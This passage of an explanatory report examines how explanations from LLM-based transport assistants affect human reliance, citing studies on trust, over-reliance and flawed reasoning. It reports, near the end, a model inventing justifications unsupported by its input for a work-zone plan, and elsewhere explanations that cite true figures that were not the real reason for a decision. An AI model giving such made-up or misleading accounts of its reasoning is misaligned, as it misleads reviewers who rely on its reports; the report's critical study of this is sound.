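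The LLM is less reliable at identifying what the traveller cares about. In a test with 120 requests from 12 people, the best version correctly identified the origin, destination and time in 98.3% of requests, but chose exactly the right set of preferences in only 67.5%. Some of these errors are matters of judgement, since people also disagree somewhat about what a request implies, such as whether mentioning a grandmother means the traveller wants a safe route. But when the LLM gets the preferences wrong, the router looks for journeys that fit those preferences instead of the traveller's own.

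The limit of two preferences can have the same effect. The system's profile of an older traveller scores accessibility and safety at 0.9 and crowding at 0.85, so the first search would ignore crowding. The limit exists because adding a third preference raised the average search time from 50 seconds to almost nine minutes. Travellers can ask for the missing preference afterwards, but only if they know the system dropped it.

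Participants chose their favourite routes for 78 journeys, and in 68% of cases only *ChatPlanner* had found the favourite. This is encouraging, although offering more routes must have helped. On a separate set of 30 journeys, it offered an average of 16.7 routes, compared with 1.6 from the standard router.

### Accurate accounts of the wrong thing

As with teLLMe, if the LLM mistranslates a question, the explanation can be an exact calculation of the wrong thing. "Will the passenger be on time?" could refer to the pick-up or the drop-off, and the explainers have a separate formula for each. If the LLM chooses the pick-up formula, the answer may be yes because the vehicle will collect the passenger on time, even though the passenger will miss a hospital appointment. Showing the interpretation first ("You asked whether the vehicle will collect the passenger on time") would let the dispatcher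 correct it.

An answer can also report a true figure that wasn't the reason for the decision. In another sample from the 2024 explainer by An and colleagues, a dispatcher asks about an alternative vehicle, and the planner examines 74 new futures. The answer is that the alternative still isn't the best choice, and that the passenger might arrive about 33 minutes too early, which happens in 84% of the new cases. The published scoring formula adds the requested drop-off time minus the actual one, so with a positive weight an early arrival raises the score. Unless the software differs from the formula, the planner rejected the vehicle for some other reason, such as serving fewer requests, though a dispatcher would naturally blame the early arrival. Listing how much each part of the score contributed would reveal the actual reason. If the alternative lost 12 points on requests served and 2 on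 pick-ups but gained 5 on drop-offs, the explanation should start with the 12-point loss and also mention the 5-point gain.

The record also covers only the options that the planner considered. To keep the problem manageable, An and colleagues don't let the planner move existing passengers from one vehicle to another. "Blue is the best choice" therefore means only that blue is the best of three assignments. An experienced dispatcher might see that moving one passenger from green to red would free green for this trip.

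A planner's model of the city can be wrong too. *ChatPlanner* uses real timetables, but its crowding and safety levels are random placeholder numbers. The explanation "This route avoids crowded stations" could describe its search accurately but would give the traveller no information about actual crowding in London. In paratransit, the simulated futures depend on the demand model and estimated travel times. An agency can check these by comparing forecasts with completed trips. If the planner gave each of 500 trips a 10% chance of arriving late, about 50 should have been late. If 120 were late, the agency needs to correct the travel times or the demand model before dispatchers rely on the planner's explanations, even if those explanations described the search accurately.

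## How explanations affect the people who must decide

An inaccurate explanation misleads only when somebody relies on it. It does harm when a planner accepts a bad service cut because the reason sounded good, or when a passenger takes the wheel from a car that was driving well because the car's explanation was wrong. A false claim that few people ride the Sunday bus does little harm if the transit board would keep the bus anyway.

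### Trust and appropriate reliance

Trust is an attitude towards a system, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire, while reliance is what people do with its advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) uses "appropriate reliance" to mean accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. People over-rely when they accept incorrect advice and under-rely when they reject correct advice.

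An explanation can raise trust and make reliance less appropriate. Suppose a planner reviews 100 recommendations from the assistant, of which 70 are good and 30 are bad:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Planner's trust, from 1 to 7 | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| Good recommendations accepted | 56 of 70 | 63 of 70 |
| Bad recommendations accepted | 9 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Right decisions in total | 77 | 69 |

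With explanations, the planner trusts the assistant more and makes eight more mistakes. If 95 of the 100 recommendations were good, and the planner accepted the same shares of good and bad ones as before, explanations would instead raise the number of right decisions from about 80 to 87. In this example, explanations improve decisions overall only if the assistant is right more than 83% of the time. Even then, the planner accepts more of the bad recommendations, which matters if a wrongful cut does much more harm than a missed saving.

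A survey of the planner's trust would not have revealed any of this. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), explanations raised users' average trust in a diagnostic system from 7.3 to 8.8, above the 8.4 they gave their own manual work. The paper presents this result as evidence of misplaced trust, but ratings alone can't show whether the trust was justified.

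Experiments that do measure appropriate reliance have mixed results. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 of them and counted seven in which explanations or other interventions improved appropriate reliance, five in which they made it worse and six with no clear effect. Twenty of the 22 studied novices, so the results are weak evidence of what an experienced planner would do.

### What explanations and sources do to reliance

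Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 American adults eight difficult factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Every question came with an answer from "Theta", a fictional LLM that was right half the time. The researchers varied whether the answer included an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither.

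| What participants saw | Right when Theta was right | Right when Theta was wrong | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% | 58 seconds |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 64 seconds |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 79 seconds |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 82 seconds |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether or not it was right. They still raised overall accuracy slightly, from 44.5% to 47.7%, because fewer people rejected correct answers. Sources alone raised it more, to 52.6%, and were the only addition that clearly reduced over-reliance.

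That ranking depends on how accurate the assistant is. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved the same way, they would have answered 74% of the questions correctly with both additions and 69% with sources alone. The questions were also unusually hard, since the researchers chose ones that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study could answer.

Theta's sources were real and mostly accurate, and a bad citation could easily make things worse. Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. When Theta was wrong and had supplied sources, people who opened at least one answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who opened none. Opening sources roughly doubled the time per question, from 1.08 to 2.11 minutes. Participants chose whether to click, so part of the difference in accuracy may come from the kind of person who checks sources.

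In a smaller study, Kim and colleagues asked 16 people to think aloud while using ChatGPT. Nine treated its explanations as at least somewhat faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers, some because the text went step by step and others because it cited sources. Three people who knew a lot about LLMs firmly rejected this. A board that reads the assistant's reason for cutting Route 12 will probably make the same assumption as the nine.

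Expertise gives some protection against following an AI's wrong suggestions. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online participants made tutoring decisions with suggestions from an AI. Written reasoning increased over-reliance, while highlighting parts of the text had no notable effect. With both kinds of explanation, the tutors were wrong in 72% of the cases where the AI was wrong, and the online participants were wrong in 84%.

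### Gaps are harder to see than contradictions

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested which errors in a model's reasoning readers notice. Each of 800 online workers saw a picture and a short description of a social situation, along with a model's step-by-step judgement of whether the behaviour was acceptable. The researchers had either left the reasoning intact or altered it by removing an important step, inserting a contradiction or adding an invented detail.

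| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error | Average agreement, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 4.21 |
| Step missing | 39.4% | 4.00 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 |

Leaving a step out of the reasoning barely reduced readers' agreement with the judgement. Omissions were also the most common error in unedited reasoning from six models. These readers had a better chance than most of noticing errors, because the survey asked them about errors and they could compare the reasoning with the picture. If the assistant leaves the manager's note out of its reasons for cutting Route 12, a board member who has never seen the note has nothing to compare those reasons with.

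Confident wording, such as "definitely" or "without doubt", lowered readers' odds of reporting an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording, without noticeably changing their agreement or trust. Some of that drop may come from fewer false alarms. An agency can still tell its assistant to avoid such phrases without adding to reading time.

Contradictions also helped some of Kim and colleagues' participants reject wrong answers. Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In the Brazil example, Theta answered yes, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which put Brazil's share at just under half. People still agreed with 69.7% of the self-contradictory wrong answers, compared with 83.3% of the consistent ones. Because only three questions had self-contradictory explanations, some of the difference may come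 from the questions themselves. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could highlight contradictions for the reader, but they didn't test this.

### Passengers who lose confidence in good driving

When an error is easy to see, an explanation can instead make people rely on the system too little. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) showed 232 people short videos of simulated drives by an automated car. Each person saw each of their scenes three times. The car drove identically and competently every time, but the explanation changed. The accurate explanation might be "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." Another gave the wrong reason, such as a cyclist, and the last got both the reason and the action wrong, such as by saying the car was merging right.

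| Rating | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would rely on the car rather than take control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| Comfort relying on the car, from 0 to 10 | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in its driving, from 0 to 10 | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

People became less confident in the car's driving even though only the wording of the explanations had changed. Their inference may be sensible, although the result surprised Kaufman and colleagues. A car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist might fail to recognise the next pedestrian at all. The inference fails if the text comes from a separate component that has no influence on the steering, as in OneVL. A passenger has no way of knowing when this is the case.

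The effect is probably smaller in a real car. Participants watched the same scene three times, which makes a wrong explanation stand out. They were also mostly young, and they rated videos rather than deciding whether to take the wheel.

Explanations that reveal many such errors can also make passengers anxious. In *A Transparency Paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) put 39 people in a virtual-reality driving simulator. Some explanations named the road user the car had detected, such as a cyclist stopped in its lane, so they revealed any misidentification. Others were vague enough to conceal it. Passengers felt more anxious and less safe when specific explanations revealed many errors than when they revealed few. It is unclear whether vague explanations would have reassured them. The paper's abstract links vague explanations to lower feelings of safety, but its introduction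 reports that specificity had no significant effect on perceived safety. Details about errors are more useful to a remote operator or an engineer, who could act on them, than to these passengers, who couldn't take control of the car.

### Reading a model's inputs as causes in the world

An explanation can distort a decision even when every figure in it is accurate. Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022) argue in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* that this happens with explanations that list a model's most important inputs, as SHAP does. For example, "High risk because the applicant is over 56" describes the model's calculation, but readers can mistake it for a fact about the job market. To a reader who already believes that older people struggle to find work, the explanation seems to confirm that belief. The reader then becomes surer of this prediction than of an equally accurate one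 with an unfamiliar reason.

Suppose a model forecasts 11 Sunday boardings per trip on each of two bus routes. SHAP attributes the first forecast mainly to car ownership and the second mainly to the number of stops. A planner who believes that car owners avoid buses may feel surer about cutting the first route, even though the forecasts are equally reliable.

Wan and colleagues tested the idea at six job centres of a European public employment agency. An algorithm rated newly registered people's risk of long-term unemployment as low, medium or high. Counsellors could keep or change the rating, then scored their confidence in the final rating from 1 to 5. At three of the centres, they also saw the six inputs with the largest SHAP values. The researchers inferred from the counsellors' decisions which facts, such as age or receiving a particular benefit, mattered most to them.

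At the centres that displayed SHAP values, the difference in confidence between cases where at least four of the six inputs matched those facts and cases where none did was 0.28 points larger, in favour of the matching cases. It was only 0.03 points larger when the comparison cases could have up to two matches.

This is reasonable evidence that familiar reasons make people more confident, but weaker evidence that decisions got worse, because Wan and colleagues didn't compare the ratings with who later found work. The extra confidence might be justified if the counsellors' experience was accurate, since two sources would then agree. With only three centres in each group, local differences could have affected the result, and the significance tests didn't account for this because they reshuffled individual cases rather than whole centres.

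Wan and colleagues recommend training people in how the algorithm works, showing them real outcomes, and telling them explicitly that an explanation doesn't show what causes outcomes in the real world. An agency could build that warning into its wording by writing "the model's forecast is lower because car ownership is high" instead of "ridership is low because people own cars". No one has tested whether planners would read the two differently.

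### When an explanation makes an error cheap to check

The case for explanations is that they give people something specific to verify. A planner who is told only "cut Route 12" has to repeat the analysis to check it, which might take half a day. If the assistant adds that the route averages 11 boardings a trip against a standard of 15, the planner can look up both numbers in two minutes, whether or not they are why the assistant recommended the cut. For sixty routes, checking would take two hours instead of 30 working days, so planners might do it.

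This would explain much of the pattern in the experiments. Readers caught contradictions more often than omissions because the conflicting statements were on the page, and people watching driving videos could see that what the explanation called a cyclist was a pedestrian. For most of Theta's wrong explanations, readers had to open a source to find any sign of the error.

*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) provides a small example from transport. Controllers watched two software agents direct simulated flights on a display that marked the aircraft each agent treated as relevant to its next decision. One agent, Hawk, had marked an aircraft because a faster one behind was catching up with it. The controllers saw that the gap was closing at only 12 knots (one nautical mile every five minutes), "which is basically nothing",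 and concluded that Hawk was too cautious.

The other agent, Falcon, also displayed its complete plan for every aircraft, which one controller called "a lot to interpret". These findings are preliminary. The paper doesn't report how many controllers took part or how many errors they caught, and neither agent is an LLM. Still, the display let experts judge a mistake by looking at one marked aircraft instead of reading a paragraph of explanation.

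Longer explanations can be harder to check. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) complained that models' chains of thought were long, repetitive and hard to follow. A dispatcher with several late vehicles also has a lot to think about, and people in that position are more likely to skip checking automated advice, according to research summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026).

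### Judging before seeing the advice

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes remedies that teach people about the system from those that make people weigh the evidence themselves. An agency can do the latter by having planners record their own decision before they see the assistant's. Planners then can't mistake its reasoning for their own, and the agency can see when the advice changed their minds.

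In *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, Jirak and colleagues (2026) studied 66 maritime professionals and students, about half of them captains or officers of the watch. Participants first assessed two simulated encounters between ships, then saw an AI assistant's decision and how much speed and rudder had contributed to it. Most disagreed that the assistant had changed what they intended to do.

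That result doesn't show that judging first prevents over-reliance. The assistant was always right and the participants had mostly reached the correct decision already, so they had little reason to change it. Everyone judged first, so there was no comparison group. Several participants worried about over-reliance in practice, particularly that junior officers would stop learning to judge traffic for themselves.

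The study also didn't measure the added time, which could be considerable because the planner has to make every decision without help first. At five minutes a route, sixty routes would take five hours. An agency could limit this step to decisions that are hard to reverse, such as withdrawing the only Sunday bus to a hospital.

No published experiment appears to have tested how explanations change transport planners' decisions, but an example in *Large Language Model-Assisted Preparation of Transportation Management Plans* suggests why one would be useful. Engineers had left the justification column of a real work-zone plan blank. The model filled it in for every measure it proposed, with entries such as "Work will be completed in 3 stages" that nothing in its input supported. A reviewer might reasonably take a completed column as a sign that somebody had thought about each measure. The paper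 leaves evaluation by practitioners to future work.

A transit agency could run a small experiment to test how explanations affect its planners' decisions. It could take 40 past service proposals, plant a serious error in ten, and randomly assign planners to see the assistant's recommendations with no explanation, an explanation, or an explanation and links to the ridership log. The agency would learn more by counting the good and bad proposals each group accepts and timing the reviews than by asking planners how much they trust the assistant.
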